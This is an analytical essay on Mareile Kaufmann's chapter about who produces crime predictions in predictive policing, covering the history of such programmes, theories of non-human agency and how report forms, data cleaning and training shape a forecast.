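# Mareile Kaufmann's "Who connects the dots?" and agency in predictive policing

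## The chapter, its question and the police software it studied

Mareile Kaufmann's *Who connects the dots?* (2019) is a book chapter about software that forecasts crime for the police. Kaufmann, a criminologist at the University of Oslo, asks who or what finds the patterns in crime data that officers then act on. She argues that police officers, software developers, report forms, datasets and algorithms produce a prediction together, and that each has some agency, by which she means roughly the capacity to affect what happens. The chapter is about twenty pages long and draws mainly on interviews with people who build or use such software.

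### Predictive policing

Predictive policing uses data analysis to forecast where crime is likely, or who is likely to be involved, so that police can act beforehand. It is based on the observation that a few places and a small share of people account for much of the crime. The term caught on in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with US federal officials on crime forecasting. That history comes from *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank.

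PredPol is the best-known place-based system, meaning one that forecasts where and when crime will occur. It grew out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. Its makers borrowed a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that one burglary raises the chance of another nearby soon after. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, explained at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) that the same group may come back, or the street may have some weakness that attracts other thieves. The software used the type, place and time of past incidents to mark boxes on a map, about 500 feet on each side, where the risk of a particular crime was highest. Officers then patrolled the boxes or parked a police car there.

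Person-based systems produce forecasts or risk scores about individuals. From 2012 the Chicago police kept a Strategic Subject List, which scored residents from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of becoming a "party to violence", as shooter or victim. According to the R Street Institute, by 2016 more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to draw the department's attention. The algorithm flagged Robert McDaniel, who had a limited criminal record, and police came to his home to warn him.

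### The author and the book

The University of Oslo lists Kaufmann as a professor whose fields include digital criminology, surveillance, and science and technology studies. According to her university profile, she relies heavily on interviews with intelligence officers, forensic scientists, hackers, artists and children. Around the time of the chapter, she was running a postdoctoral project at Oslo on how digital technologies influence ideas about crime, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Mareile Kaufmann, Ph.D.* A companion article on predictive policing, which she wrote with Simon Egbert and Matthias Leese, won a prize from the *British Journal of Criminology*.

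Leese also edited, with Marijn Hoijtink, the volume in which the chapter appeared, *Technology and Agency in International Relations*. In their introduction, *How (not) to talk about technology* (2019), they argue that scholars in their own discipline, the study of politics between states, have mostly treated technology in one of two ways. Some see it as a neutral tool under full human control, so that a longer-range missile just gives a state more of the power it already wanted. Others see it as a force with a direction of its own, which changes society from outside. Both groups treat technology as a finished product and don't ask who built it or which assumptions went into it. Leese and Hoijtink want scholars to study technology as a part of politics, by examining how people design, install and use it and what they become able to do in the process. Other contributors apply this approach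 to drones, satellite images of North Korea, blockchain and the European Union's visa database.

Software that helps a city's police decide where to patrol looks out of place in that company. Kaufmann defends including it because the practice of searching data for patterns and turning them into automated recommendations has spread well beyond the police, into media use, commerce and political decision-making in many countries. She also sees predictive policing as part of a worldwide growth in private, digital security work, which criminologists and scholars of international relations would understand better if they talked to each other more. The first argument is plausible, but it relies on analogy, since the chapter contains no case from outside policing. The interviews offer better support, because the people and products came from different countries and Kaufmann found that comparable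 problems arose when people built and used such software.

### The question in the title

Connecting the dots means seeing how scattered facts fit together. In crime prediction, the dots are records of incidents that somebody reported and an officer wrote up. Kaufmann therefore asks both who detects the pattern and who makes the dots appear.

The usual debate covers only the first of these. Sceptics worry that intelligent algorithms will find patterns with no human analyst watching, while enthusiasts welcome the same prospect. Kaufmann objects that both camps assume either a human or a machine intelligence finds the patterns, and then argue over which gets better results. She thinks this is a false choice, because the process involves more than one kind of agency and more than one kind of oversight. When she asked one interviewee whether people would be out of the loop in creating predictions,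 the interviewee replied that someone would still need to push the "On" button. Much of the chapter shows how much people have already done before that point. If they only pushed the button, the sceptics would be more or less right.

In the abstract of an undated talk, *Predictive Policing Beyond Tools*, Kaufmann connects the question to a change in what critics said. For years they had objected that prediction tools threatened the presumption of innocence and due process, that the tools discriminated, and that their makers kept the variables secret. More recently, some critics began to say that the tool itself has the power to change society. Critics who believe this will look for problems in the algorithm, but anyone who shares Kaufmann's view will also want to examine the police report form and the work of the people who cleaned the database.

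### Seven programs and eleven interviews

Kaufmann draws on seven prediction programs, which she does not name, and 11 interviews with experts, police staff, software developers and programmers. She uses "developers" for people who represent the whole product and "programmers" for those who write and train its algorithm, though some interviewees did both. She identifies the interviewees only by letter, from A to K. Norway's national centre for research data approved the use of the material in that anonymous form.

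Kaufmann asked people to describe how they worked together on an algorithm, who turned assumptions about crime into variables, which data they used for training, how the software's owners introduced it in police stations, and what officers did with the results. She did not watch anyone use the software at work. She writes that observation would have been the ideal method, but it would have meant travelling to three continents and at least five countries.

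Kaufmann set out to study how algorithms influence the way police understand crime, and perhaps even what they count as a crime. Security studies had recently turned towards material things, and this led her to expect that she would write mainly about the agency of algorithms. She started with the software products but soon found that she could not answer her question by studying them alone. To say what an algorithm did, she had to know where its data came from, what attitudes to technology already existed in the police, and who had made which decisions along the way. She concluded that she could not leave out human agency. Leese and Hoijtink summarise the change a little differently, as a move from questions of agency to larger social and political developments. In Kaufmann's own account, agency remained the subject throughout, but she brought human agency back into the analysis.

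Eleven interviews is a small number for seven products in at least five countries. That is fewer than two people per product, and some of the interviewees were outside experts. Because interviewees are identified only by letter, their disagreements are also hard to interpret. One developer wants to connect every available database while another prefers a few select variables, and a reader cannot tell whether they differ in outlook or were building different kinds of software. The sample certainly included different kinds. Interviewee J described algorithms that deal only with burglaries, while interviewee D described one that links individuals to criminal groups, which is much closer to the Chicago list than to PredPol.

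Nearly all the testimony comes from people who make, sell, use or study the software. Kaufmann interviewed nobody as someone whom the police had stopped, visited or scored because of a prediction, so anything the chapter reports about effects on such people is second-hand. Much of its information about patrol officers is also second-hand, from developers. This does not seriously weaken her main claim that people and things shape a prediction at many points, because a few credible accounts are enough to show that a report form, for example, can limit what an algorithm later finds, though not how often that happens or how much the form matters compared with the algorithm.

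### Police prediction since 2019

Interviewee J said, "Predictive policing will be standard police procedure in 10 years' time." J also expected it to change police culture and create new tasks. Ten years from publication is 2029.

In the United States, by contrast, the best-known programs soon ended. Chicago ended its list in 2019, after RAND, a research organisation, had evaluated the first version and found no reduction in gun violence. Los Angeles shut down a person-focused program called LASER the same year. The police department's inspector general had also found too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime, and the department dropped the software in 2020. Santa Cruz, the Californian city where PredPol began, banned predictive policing that year. The sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, kept his program longer. His office had used an algorithm to pick out likely future offenders,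 some of them minors, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. In 2024 it settled a civil-rights suit by paying four residents $105,000 and agreeing to end the program permanently. The R Street Institute, which describes all these cases, is not hostile to the idea of prediction but still considers the value of the commercial products unproven.

Controlled tests have provided little evidence that predictive policing reduces crime. RAND's randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, of a model built by the police department, found no meaningful drop in property crime. In a Philadelphia experiment, property crime fell by 31 percent in predicted areas where police stationed marked cars, but Jerry Ratcliffe of Temple University, who worked on the experiment, told a National Academies workshop that this meant three fewer crimes over three months in three patrolled squares.

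Other predictive systems are still in use. Risk terrain modelling scores locations by features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, so it can flag a place before anyone has recorded a crime there. The R Street Institute credits it with reducing crime in several American cities, where police and others tailored their response to what made a place risky. Systems that make predictions about people also remain in use. In September 2026, Tim Cushing wrote on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page that the news site 404 Media had found secretive US Border Patrol units analysing Americans' financial activity. The units pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime.

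Predictive policing has also persisted in Europe, with less publicity. *Civil Rights Organisations Criticise Predictive Policing Projects* (Wahl, 2025) reports that three civil-rights organisations published a study in April 2025 of location-focused and other predictive projects in the Belgian police. Carlo Gatti examined two closed algorithms in use in Italy and found no systematic data from the people who develop or use such tools there, according to AlphaGalileo's *Predictive policing based on algorithms causes concern, shows new study*. In *Critical Perspectives on Predictive Policing* (2025), edited by Galis, Gundhus and Vradis, Giorgos Mattes describes STATUS, a system the Swedish police use mostly to follow crime trends and find hot spots. One of his interviewees there rated it as good for detection and "a little bit" good for prediction. The police plan to replace it with KUPOL, which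 keeps the same algorithm but can draw hot-spot maps directly and weigh crimes by the harm they do.

People disagree about whether STATUS counts as predictive policing. The term has no legal definition, as AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Policing* points out, and companies and police forces have adopted and dropped it as its reputation changed. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and announced that "predictive" did not accurately describe its business. In the same statement, it said that it used records of what happened, where and when to identify the places at highest risk, which is what it had always done. Another company, SoundThinking, has since absorbed its clients and sells prediction as part of a larger package. The R Street Institute notes that vendors now prefer the terms "data fusion" and "real-time intelligence".

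Björn Karlsson and Vasilis Galis trace one such change of label in their chapter of the 2025 volume. In 2016 the Danish police bought a platform from the American company Palantir and named it POL-INTEL. At the time, they readily told parliament that predictive policing had given good results abroad, for instance against burglary. Then, while parliament was considering the law that would make the platform legal, American criticism of Palantir reached the Danish press. When the two researchers met the POL-INTEL team in December 2019, an officer told them that the platform had nothing to do with predictive policing and that the police did "intelligence-led policing". In 2021, when a member of parliament asked again, the national police denied using the platform to predict either individual offending or wider crime patterns. In the same answer, they said that officers might plan patrols from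 data on where and when burglaries typically occur.

Karlsson and Galis conclude that the boundary of "predictive policing" shifts with political and commercial interests, and they decline to define it themselves. Their documents are strong evidence that the Danish police changed the word more than the practice. It is less clear that the term has no sensible boundary. A Palantir employee they interviewed objected that firms like PredPol build statistical models to project what will happen at a given place and time, which is different from drawing broad inferences for planning. This distinction was convenient for Palantir, but it is a real technical difference, and without some such boundary the term would cover any officer who marks crimes on a map.

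J's forecast looks wrong if we count only crime prediction sold as a separate product, which has largely receded in the United States, but nearly right if we also count prediction built into other police software. Such built-in prediction has become common. Ferguson told the National Academies workshop that everyday police systems now routinely include predictive analytics. Kaufmann, who wrote the afterword to the 2025 volume, calls prediction in some ways "mundane". Because she never named the seven programs, nobody outside her project can say how many of them are still running, or under what name.

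## What it means to say that data and software act

In everyday speech, to act is to do something on purpose. An officer who decides to drive down a certain street acts in this sense, but the car does not. Leese and Hoijtink trace this view to a philosophical tradition in which only humans have agency, because only humans are self-conscious and choose freely. Kaufmann uses "agency" more broadly, to mean a capacity to make a difference. This capacity arises in relations between people and things and does not require intention or awareness.

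This broad use dates back to at least 1841, when the scholar William Whewell wrote that various "agencies" could do the same work: men, horses, water, wind or steam. Pickering (1993) cites him in *The Mangle of Practice*, a study of how physicists work with their instruments. The Oxford dictionary definition that Leese and Hoijtink quote, "action or intervention producing a particular effect", does not mention purpose.

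Kaufmann thinks it is too cautious to speak of technology's "effects" or "consequences", as most writers on the subject prefer to do. Her reason is practical. Some software developers think of an algorithm as having good and bad effects, and they expect a newer algorithm to fix the bad ones. But if an algorithm helps to produce what the police know about crime, replacing it will change that knowledge, and the new algorithm will shape it too.

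### Where the idea comes from

Kaufmann builds her concept from several writers who do not fully agree. The psychologist James Gibson argued in the 1960s that an object's shape makes some actions possible and others not. An object's affordance is what it makes easy, hard or impossible. On a police report form, for example, an officer can record only what the form has fields for. Kaufmann extends the idea to datasets. A table with the type, place and time of each burglary, for instance, lets an analyst map burglaries but not work out which burglars know each other. Gibson's idea is the easiest to accept, because we can still say that the officer does the writing and the form only limits it.

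The French sociologist Bruno Latour helped to develop actor-network theory, which explains events by tracing the links between people and things. He used the word "actant" for anything that makes a difference to a course of action, whether or not it has intentions. His examples include a hammer, a door closer, a cat and a list. Chicago's Strategic Subject List fits too, since without it officers would probably not have visited Robert McDaniel. The idea goes further than that of an affordance, which is something a person could do with a thing, because an actant has changed what somebody did. Kaufmann cautions that the common claim that objects "mediate" between people can make them sound like go-betweens, when an object may well be at the centre of the network.

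The political theorist Jane Bennett argues that things have a force of their own, which she calls thing-power. In her account, things shut down, shape, start and burn. Leese and Hoijtink retell her main example, the North American blackout of 2003, which affected about 50 million people. Several generators in Ohio and Michigan went offline, and electricity shifted to other lines. A brush fire burnt one line, others touched trees, and one plant after another disconnected, almost without human interference. The blackout is not a pure case of thing-power, since people built the grid and decide how often to cut back the trees beside power lines. A smaller example from policing is software that determines when officers should stop mapping a criminal network.

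Nadine Voelkner, who studies human security, works with assemblages, which are changing arrangements of people, things and practices that keep absorbing some parts and discarding others. She calls them "circumstantial, unstable, and unpredictable". Kaufmann responds that an assemblage can also be stable, reproducing both itself and the role of the things inside it. The Swedish police, for example, planned to replace their STATUS system with KUPOL but keep the same algorithm. Thinking in assemblages adds a history to Latour's network, so a researcher can ask which parts have survived a change of software, law or police chief.

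Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist theorist, coined "intra-action" for what she calls the "mutual constitution of entangled agencies". She means that things become what they are through their encounter, whereas "interaction" suggests that they were already complete when they met. For example, burglars may visit a street often, but the street becomes a hot spot only once residents have reported the burglaries, officers have recorded them, and software has divided the map into boxes and ranked the boxes.

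Kaufmann's preferred word is co-constitution, which she uses for two claims. Her main claim is that people and things jointly produce a prediction. The second, much stronger claim is that people and technologies make each other what they are. Her interviews support the first claim well, but the evidence they provide for the second is mostly expectations, such as interviewee J's forecast that prediction will change police culture.

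### The argument in steps

Kaufmann does not set out her argument formally, but it comes to this:

1. To act is to make a difference to an outcome.
2. Datasets and algorithms make a difference to crime predictions.
3. They do so only in relations with people and other things.
4. So agency belongs to the relations, and nobody can assign it wholly to humans or wholly to technology.

Many readers will resist the idea that making a difference is enough to count as acting. A reviewer of the whole volume for E-IR, an international relations website, accepts that machines perform tasks and affect political life, but asks whether this is "acting" or merely "functioning". The reviewer argues that machines do only what people design them to do, which makes it hard to tell where human agency ends and any other kind begins. The reviewer adds that the contributors acknowledge this question but don't explore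 it deeply.

Acting differs from functioning, even though designers don't determine everything that software and forms do. Programmers don't choose each final setting of software that learns from data, and whoever drew up a police form may not have intended everything it leaves out. But an officer can have a reason for stopping a driver, and can be wrong about it, whereas an algorithm that ranks a street highly has only produced an output. Software therefore acts only if acting means making a difference rather than doing something for a reason, and in that sense a rainstorm that keeps a burglar at home also acts. The premise that data and software act is a decision about how to use the word "act", and it is worth adopting only if it helps a researcher notice things that others have missed.

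Pickering shows how saying that things act can help without erasing the difference between people and things. He holds that things have agency but only humans have intentions, because humans set goals for a future that does not yet exist and then try to bring it about. He sees no reason to suppose that televisions or DNA molecules do this. His main example is the bubble chamber, a tank of superheated liquid in which passing particles leave trails of bubbles. Its inventor, Donald Glaser, wanted to use it on cosmic rays, partly to avoid the "factory environment" of the big particle accelerators. Because cosmic rays arrive erratically, he wired the chamber to a detector that would trigger it when one came through. No tracks appeared. After trying a series of other triggers, Glaser concluded that the tracks vanished before the chamber could expand, and he took his invention to the accelerators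 after all. The chamber's behavior led him to give up his goal, although the chamber had no intentions.

Kaufmann could adopt this position at little cost. Nothing in her account of forms and datasets depends on their having intentions.

### Who reports what the software does

Showing that datasets and algorithms make a difference seems easier, but sociologists of science have long argued over how they could know such a thing. In *Epistemological chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) attacked two well-known attempts to show it. One was Callon's (1986) *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, which examined a scientific controversy over the decline of scallops in a Breton bay and abandoned any prior distinction between the natural and the social. The other was a paper by Latour on door closers.

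Pickering restates their objection as a dilemma. A sociologist who studies what scientists say about scallops is still studying humans, because those accounts are human products. But to say what the scallops themselves do, the sociologist has to defer to scientists, who have the instruments and concepts for that. Collins (2014), in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, later defended the assumption behind the objection, that almost nobody observes the facts of science directly. Collins had followed the search for gravitational waves for more than 40 years. He argued that even the specialists know most of what they know about the waves from hearsay, and that what they witness themselves depends on trust in colleagues, meters and computers.

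This dilemma applies to Kaufmann's chapter, since most of what she reports about algorithms comes from people describing them. She concedes a similar problem in an endnote: humans measure the influence that things have, so humans also decide what counts as agency. She does not try to solve this, but maintains that agency cannot be reduced to technology or to humans. She also writes that she traces relations to raise the question of what counts as knowledge, rather than to produce reproducible knowledge. That lowers the standard she has to meet, but it should not excuse the factual parts of her account. Another researcher could check, for example, whether a certain form keeps certain information from an algorithm.

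Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, replied that only their approach could resolve the quandary. In Pickering's reading, they appealed to semiotics, the study of signs. In a text, people and things alike can appear as agents, fade away and change places, and an entity can change from real to socially constructed and back. Pickering thought this ingenious but a retreat, because it turns attention from what instruments do to how texts represent them. His own answer is to follow the work as it happens. No one knows beforehand what a new machine will do, so at that stage the scientist is no better placed than the sociologist. Kaufmann cannot make full use of this answer because she relied on interviews.

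A simpler reply for software is that an analyst can run the same program on two datasets, or two programs on the same dataset, and compare the predictions. Kaufmann reports that in some cases the same datasets led to different results, which suggests that something besides the data made a difference. People have to run and describe the comparison, but they do not cause the difference by doing so, just as seismologists do not cause the earthquakes they report. Collins and Yearley give a good reason to distrust a developer's account of what an algorithm does, but no reason to think that the algorithm does nothing.

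### Shared but unequal agency

Leese and Hoijtink argue that technologies act only together with people, and they support this with examples of supposedly autonomous systems. A team on the ground operates a military drone, analysts feed counterterrorism software with data every day, and security officers check the alerts from surveillance cameras. Kaufmann goes further and writes that algorithms "always collaborate with humans". Evidence from seven programs cannot establish that this is always true. The claim also risks becoming empty. An algorithm can test new parameters automatically, and Kaufmann can still call this collaboration because people set it up and supplied the data. By that standard, no machine could count as acting alone, however little people had to do with it.

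Claudia Aradau, a professor of international politics at King's College London, raises a related worry in the interview that closes the volume, *Technology, agency, critique* by Aradau, Hoijtink and Leese (2019). She calls "relational" a vague concept and, drawing on the geographer John Allen, warns that writers on assemblages tend to describe the elements and neglect what the relations between them consist of. She proposes following controversies, as she and Tobias Blanke did with the court cases and scandals after Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance. Aradau credits Kaufmann with the same approach, but Kaufmann follows it only in part. She records where developers disagree, for instance about how much data to collect, but she follows no lawsuit or public dispute in which the people affected could respond.

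Even if technologies act only in relations, this supports only part of the conclusion. If a prediction requires both officers' reports and an algorithm, nobody can credit it wholly to either, but it does not follow that agency belongs to the relation between them. A fire needs both a match and oxygen, and a chemist can still say what each contributes. Kaufmann calls relations "the ontological core of agency", by which she means that actors emerge from relations instead of existing before them. This view is close to Barad's, and it needs a separate argument because interviews about police software can illustrate it but not prove it.

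People and things can share agency and still have very different amounts of it. In the volume, Leese and Hoijtink summarize actor-network theory as holding that each element is equally important to the network. Aradau instead treats symmetry as a precaution. She argues that researchers should not assume at the outset who or what dominates, but should then examine how unequal power, authority and knowledge come about, including who gets to speak, who counts as an expert, and what counts as evidence. She draws support from Philipp Olbrich's chapter on satellite images of North Korea, in which he denies that people, things and institutions all matter in the same way.

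Other critics doubt that the theory leaves room for this. *What has become of critique* argues that the vocabulary of Latour and his colleagues is poorly suited to studying lasting inequality and concentrated power. In *Agency between humanism and posthumanism*, Kipnis discusses two articles which argue that Latour's idea of agency undermines critical attitudes toward capitalism, and describes their stance toward Latour as all-or-nothing.

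Aradau's version seems the right one for policing. Robert McDaniel belonged to the network that produced Chicago's list because data about him went into the algorithm, but he did not decide which facts counted. Kaufmann quotes an interviewee who said that those who work on algorithms and set them up "will become powerful people", but she does not compare their power with that of patrol officers or of the people whom the police record. Her account is much more useful for identifying the contributors to a prediction than for determining which of them could have changed it.

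### Whether technology is social, animate or able to know

Kaufmann concludes that technology in general is social, in two senses. The first is that technologies exist and act through networks, and so have active relations with people, society and other technologies. This follows almost directly from her idea of agency. In the second, more informative sense, she links the word "social" to its Latin root, meaning an ally, and describes prediction algorithms as allies of certain forms of crime prevention and of the views of crime behind them. For example, software that marks boxes on a map suits a police force that already believes in sending patrols to particular places. She writes that her study could not answer whether algorithms also have awareness, reflexivity or intentions. Interviews with the people who build and use software could hardly have answered that, and her concept of agency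 does not depend on it.

Kaufmann is more hesitant about whether technology is animate. Algorithms are not organic, but she says that they have a "body" of processing instructions, which grows as they work on data, and that they can adapt and evolve automatically, though they cannot sustain themselves. She concludes that they have a life cycle. This conclusion comes partly from her method, because she chose to tell the algorithm's history as a life story, and she admits that this choice was already a partial answer. A historian could tell the story of a car model in the same way, from design to scrapyard, without showing that cars are even close to being alive.

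Kaufmann also holds that algorithms can know, but that their knowledge rests on instruction, not deliberation. Developers, police officers, researchers and programmers supply the instructions, and the algorithm then combines parameters in ways too complex for a person to follow. "Instruction" has to include data here, because Kaufmann says elsewhere that whatever an algorithm finds comes either from its formal instructions or from the datasets it analyses. She quotes the information scientist Geoffrey Bowker, who compares this way of learning to that of a pupil who must always learn at top speed and may never "drop out for a while". An officer can stop and ask whether burglary is the right thing to predict, whereas the algorithms Kaufmann describes work towards a purpose that others have set, usually to make the police more efficient at preventing particular crimes.

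If algorithms know in this way, Kaufmann argues, then bias is a necessary part of what they know and not a defect that a better version will remove. This is right about bias in general, since every dataset leaves something out, but it does not show that any particular bias is unavoidable. A police force that records drug offences mainly in one district could start recording them elsewhere, and the predictions might change. To find out whether they had changed, and why, someone would need to understand how the algorithm reached its results. Kaufmann asks whether any mechanisms exist to make that possible, and leaves the question open.

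## How people, data and software make a crime prediction

Kaufmann answers her title question by describing the stages in a prediction algorithm's life, from the plan to build it to its use on patrol. She assembled these stages from what people told her about different products, so no single algorithm necessarily went through all of them.

### Choosing a target and gathering data

A crime prediction starts with a purpose. Interviewee I, a developer, said that before looking at any data, developers ask their clients what they want to forecast: "They decide that." This choice limits every later step. If a police force asks for burglary forecasts, it will get a map of burglary risk, which can't show whether another crime deserved the patrols more.

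Developers then need past records to train the algorithm, and they disagree about how many. Some wanted to be "greedy" and connect every available database. Interviewee C thought even sales of headache medicine might be relevant, though most countries don't register them and, C added, probably shouldn't, for data protection reasons. Others used only the type, place and time of each crime, plus the stolen goods in software for burglaries. They argued that anything more made the software harder to manage. Kaufmann presents these as two groups of developers, but she cites C in support of both positions, so the division may be less sharp than it looks.

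Kaufmann also reports that the selective developers were often more aware of how police do and don't register crimes. This awareness matters more than the number of databases, because connecting databases can add detail about a recorded burglary but will rarely reveal an unrecorded one. Interviewee G had never needed a type of data that didn't exist, whereas interviewee K called the data noisy and would have preferred other data.

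### From an incident to a database

Interviewee A explained that the program uses only incidents for which an officer has filed a formal report. If a woman sitting on her front steps tells a passing officer about a crime, the program has no record of it unless the officer writes it up. Officers also have their own ideas of what counts as a crime. Interviewee D, a police officer, estimated that about 20 percent of the police enter 80 percent of the information. If that is right, officers in this group enter on average 16 times as much as other officers, and the habits of a fairly small group shape the whole database. Kaufmann had no second source for this estimate.

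Even a conscientious officer has to interpret the form. Interviewee H gave the example of recording when police gained control of a scene, which could mean when an officer handcuffed the suspect or when someone gave first aid to a person who had been shot. Two officers could therefore enter different times for the same event.

Someone then has to digitize any paper records, and may make mistakes or lose the social context. To preserve that context, some stations required officers to add a short account of why they found something suspicious. Next, developers remove what they consider errors and sort the rest into categories. D's colleagues did this by hand and had no procedure for deciding what to keep. Other developers used automated systems that remove certain variables. Some also bought commercial databases or used Twitter posts to infer where events and crimes were taking place, and so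 inherited other people's choices about what to collect.

In later work with Matthias Leese, Kaufmann described the data as having a life cycle, in which records multiply across several databases that police use for different purposes and with different degrees of urgency. This account is more realistic than the 2019 chapter's, in which data follow a fairly straight path from report form to algorithm.

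### Training

Criminologists propose the basic patterns, programmers turn them into code, and police officers approve the result. According to interviewee B, the programmers then have the algorithm predict the crimes reported in a certain period without giving it the reports. The prediction fails, the parameters are changed, and the next prediction fails too. B said this happens millions of times.

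A parameter might be the number of days for which one burglary raises the estimated risk next door. The computer tries seven days, then ten, then 14, in combination with other settings. It keeps the values that matched more of the reported crimes and continues to vary the rest. Once the match is good enough, the developers use the algorithm on one computer while it continues to adjust its parameters on another, with data it has not yet processed. People choose the patterns, the data and the standard of success, but not the final value of each parameter.

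The patterns come from different ideas about crime. In *Predictive Policing and the Politics of Patterns*, Kaufmann, Egbert and Leese (2018) distinguish four idealised styles of identifying patterns and argue that a finished pattern hides the reasoning behind it. For example, PredPol could mark a street because of a recent burglary, while risk terrain modelling could mark the same street because of a vacant building. An officer who sees only the mark can't tell whether to warn the neighbours of a recent victim or ask the city to board up the building.

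Interviewee G described an algorithm that found a pattern nobody had expected: the phases of the moon helped to predict crime. G knew of no literature that explained why, but suggested that people may see more outside under a full moon, and stressed that the model did not treat the moon as the cause. Kaufmann counts this as a new insight discovered by the algorithm, but someone had to supply data on the moon, and G had to supply the explanation. That explanation is ambiguous, because better light could help burglars find their way or help witnesses notice them. If it helped witnesses, the phases of the moon would help to predict when crimes are reported rather than when they happen.

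The link could also be chance. If programmers test 100 irrelevant variables and accept any result that would occur by luck no more than one time in 20, about five will pass. Testing the moon link on new data would help rule this out, but Kaufmann doesn't say whether anyone did.

### Two districts with the same number of burglaries

An invented example shows how these contributions combine. Suppose a north and a south district have the same number of homes and 100 burglaries each in a year, but the police have reports of only 60 in the north and 30 in the south. A program that ranks districts by reported burglaries will rate the north as twice as risky, although the true risk is equal.

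Many people and things may have contributed to this ranking:

- The client asked for a burglary forecast and accepted police reports as the measure of burglary.
- Residents of the south called the police less often, perhaps because fewer of them had insurance.
- Some officers there dealt with a call but never filed a report.
- The report form had a code for theft that officers could find more easily than the one for burglary.
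- A cleaning program deleted reports that lacked an exact address.
- The programmers decided to count reports without correcting for the missing ones.
- The algorithm added up the reports and ranked the districts.

Changing one of these can change the ranking even if the algorithm stays the same. If each district had 60 reports, the program would have rated them equally. The programmers could also have corrected the ranking without new reports if they had known, perhaps from a survey of victims, that the police hear about 60 percent of burglaries in the north and 30 percent in the south. Dividing the north's 60 reports by 0.6 and the south's 30 by 0.3 gives an estimated 100 burglaries in each district.

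Training would not reveal the mistake. If the next year is the same, the police will again have 60 reports from the north and 30 from the south. A forecast of 60 and 30 will match these records perfectly, while a forecast of the true figure, 100 for each district, will appear to be off by 40 and 70. A computer that keeps the settings that best match the records will therefore reject the settings that describe the districts correctly. The usual test of an algorithm's success can thus leave out the same crimes as the data used to train it.

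The patrols can then widen or narrow the gap in the records. If extra officers in the north uncover ten burglaries that nobody would otherwise have reported, the gap will widen to 70 against 30. If they deter 20 burglaries and residents report 60 percent of the remaining 80, it will narrow to 48 against 30. Interviewee D found it hard to understand how actual arrests would affect the algorithm's formula.

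### Testing and use

Officers often object when they first try the software. According to interviewee A, many were frustrated because it marked one spot when they were sure the crime would happen at another. A imitated them saying, "I am smarter than this program is." Some developers thought officers' informal knowledge could improve the predictions. Interviewee E found their scepticism surprising, since officers are biased too and algorithms at least decide faster.

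A fast prediction can still be biased. Comparing the bias of people with that of software is also misleading, because the software learns from reports that officers wrote. In the invented example, an officer who insists that the south has more burglaries than the map shows may be the only person to have noticed the missing reports, or may just be prejudiced against the south. Someone could find out which by asking residents of the south about burglaries they didn't report, rather than arguing about whether people or software are more biased.

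Interviewee K recommended that an officer redo the assessment when the computer rates a risk as low and the officer thinks it is high, or the reverse. Giorgos Mattes's chapter in the volume edited by Galis and colleagues describes a similar practice in Sweden. A police coordinator who uses the STATUS system asks officers whether they are seeing what the numbers show. If they aren't, the coordinator tells them to "look harder or the numbers are wrong".

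Developers say that even when the software is in regular use, officers must still interpret its output. Interviewee A warned against flooding every hot spot with patrols, because officers would "be policing the poor minority communities", which was not the purpose of the software. Interviewee A did not know whether any police force had done this. Interviewee F opposed updating predictions in real time, because officers would be looking at their phones instead of their surroundings.

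These warnings are sensible, but they are also convenient for the developers, who can claim credit for good predictions and blame officers for taking bad ones too literally. Developers also can't expect officers to interpret much if the display shows them little more than a result. In her afterword to the 2025 volume, Kaufmann discusses a Norwegian prevention programme that sorts young people into green, yellow and red. The colours can conceal the reasons for a classification and the judgment that went into it, and officers relied mainly on the colour.

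### Police departments at work

Kaufmann's interviews don't show whether police departments work the way her interviewees described. The best early evidence on this is in Egbert and Leese's *Criminal Futures* (2021). Between 2016 and 2019, they studied 11 police departments in Germany and Switzerland, conducting 62 interviews and spending long periods watching people use the software. Both have written with Kaufmann, so they were not complete outsiders to her work, but they saw practices that she had only heard about.

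Most of the departments used PRECOBS, a German program that looks for signs that professional burglars will soon strike again nearby. Egbert and Leese describe a Monday morning in a Swiss police station in 2016. An officer loads the weekend's burglaries into a laptop, and the program marks areas where it estimates a higher risk over the next 72 hours. The officer checks the data behind each alert. He dismisses one because the break-in seems to stem from relationship troubles and is unlikely to be part of a series. For each of the others, he writes a short memo with a map and recommended measures and sends it to central planning, which forwards it to local stations.

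This supports Kaufmann's claim that people remain involved after the algorithm has produced a result. It also adds a stage she mostly skips, in which the prediction reaches patrols through memos, briefings and shift schedules. Even an accurate prediction can fail at any of these steps.

In their fieldwork, Egbert and Leese found little "Big Data" in everyday crime prediction. Most of the systems applied well-known criminological theories through simple models with few data points. PRECOBS needed little more than the time and place of a burglary, the method, the loot and the type of housing, and its main advantage was speed. Kaufmann's description of algorithms that combine information in ways too complex for people to follow may fit some of her seven products, but it doesn't fit PRECOBS.

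In the same fieldwork, records could also be wrong or change later. Departments redesigned their electronic forms to make officers fill in every required field before submitting a report, but an officer who couldn't remember the code for residential burglary might enter the general code for larceny. Analysts also described cases that changed after further investigation. One said that new information might arrive three days later and lead to a burglary being reclassified as property damage. By then a 72-hour alert would be over, and officers could have spent all of it patrolling an area because of the supposed burglary.

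More recent research complicates Kaufmann's point about forms. For *Adding Government to Proof* (2025), Leese spent a week inside a Swiss cantonal police department and conducted 19 interviews there and at related offices in 2023 and 2024. A senior crime analyst told him, "We still think in the form of documents." Officers write reports about individual cases for prosecutors and judges, and much of the important information is in free text, which a computer can't simply count.

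The analysts tried to replace some of the free text with checkboxes, but mostly failed. Managers feared that officers would tick boxes without thinking. A data manager who had trained as an officer recalled caring mainly that "the handcuffs clicked". Some analysts came to doubt the plan too, and one objected that a ticked box shows only which officer ticked it and when.

So the analysts searched the documents themselves. One recalled that, for a study of sexualised violence, 25 percent of their data came from reports in which the officer had left the relevant box empty but described the offence in the text. Kaufmann's interviewees stressed that a form collects only what it has fields for. In the department Leese studied, a free-text field let officers record much more, but that information stayed out of the statistics until an analyst looked for it. His study covers one department and general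 crime analysis, so it can't show how often such gaps distort a forecast.

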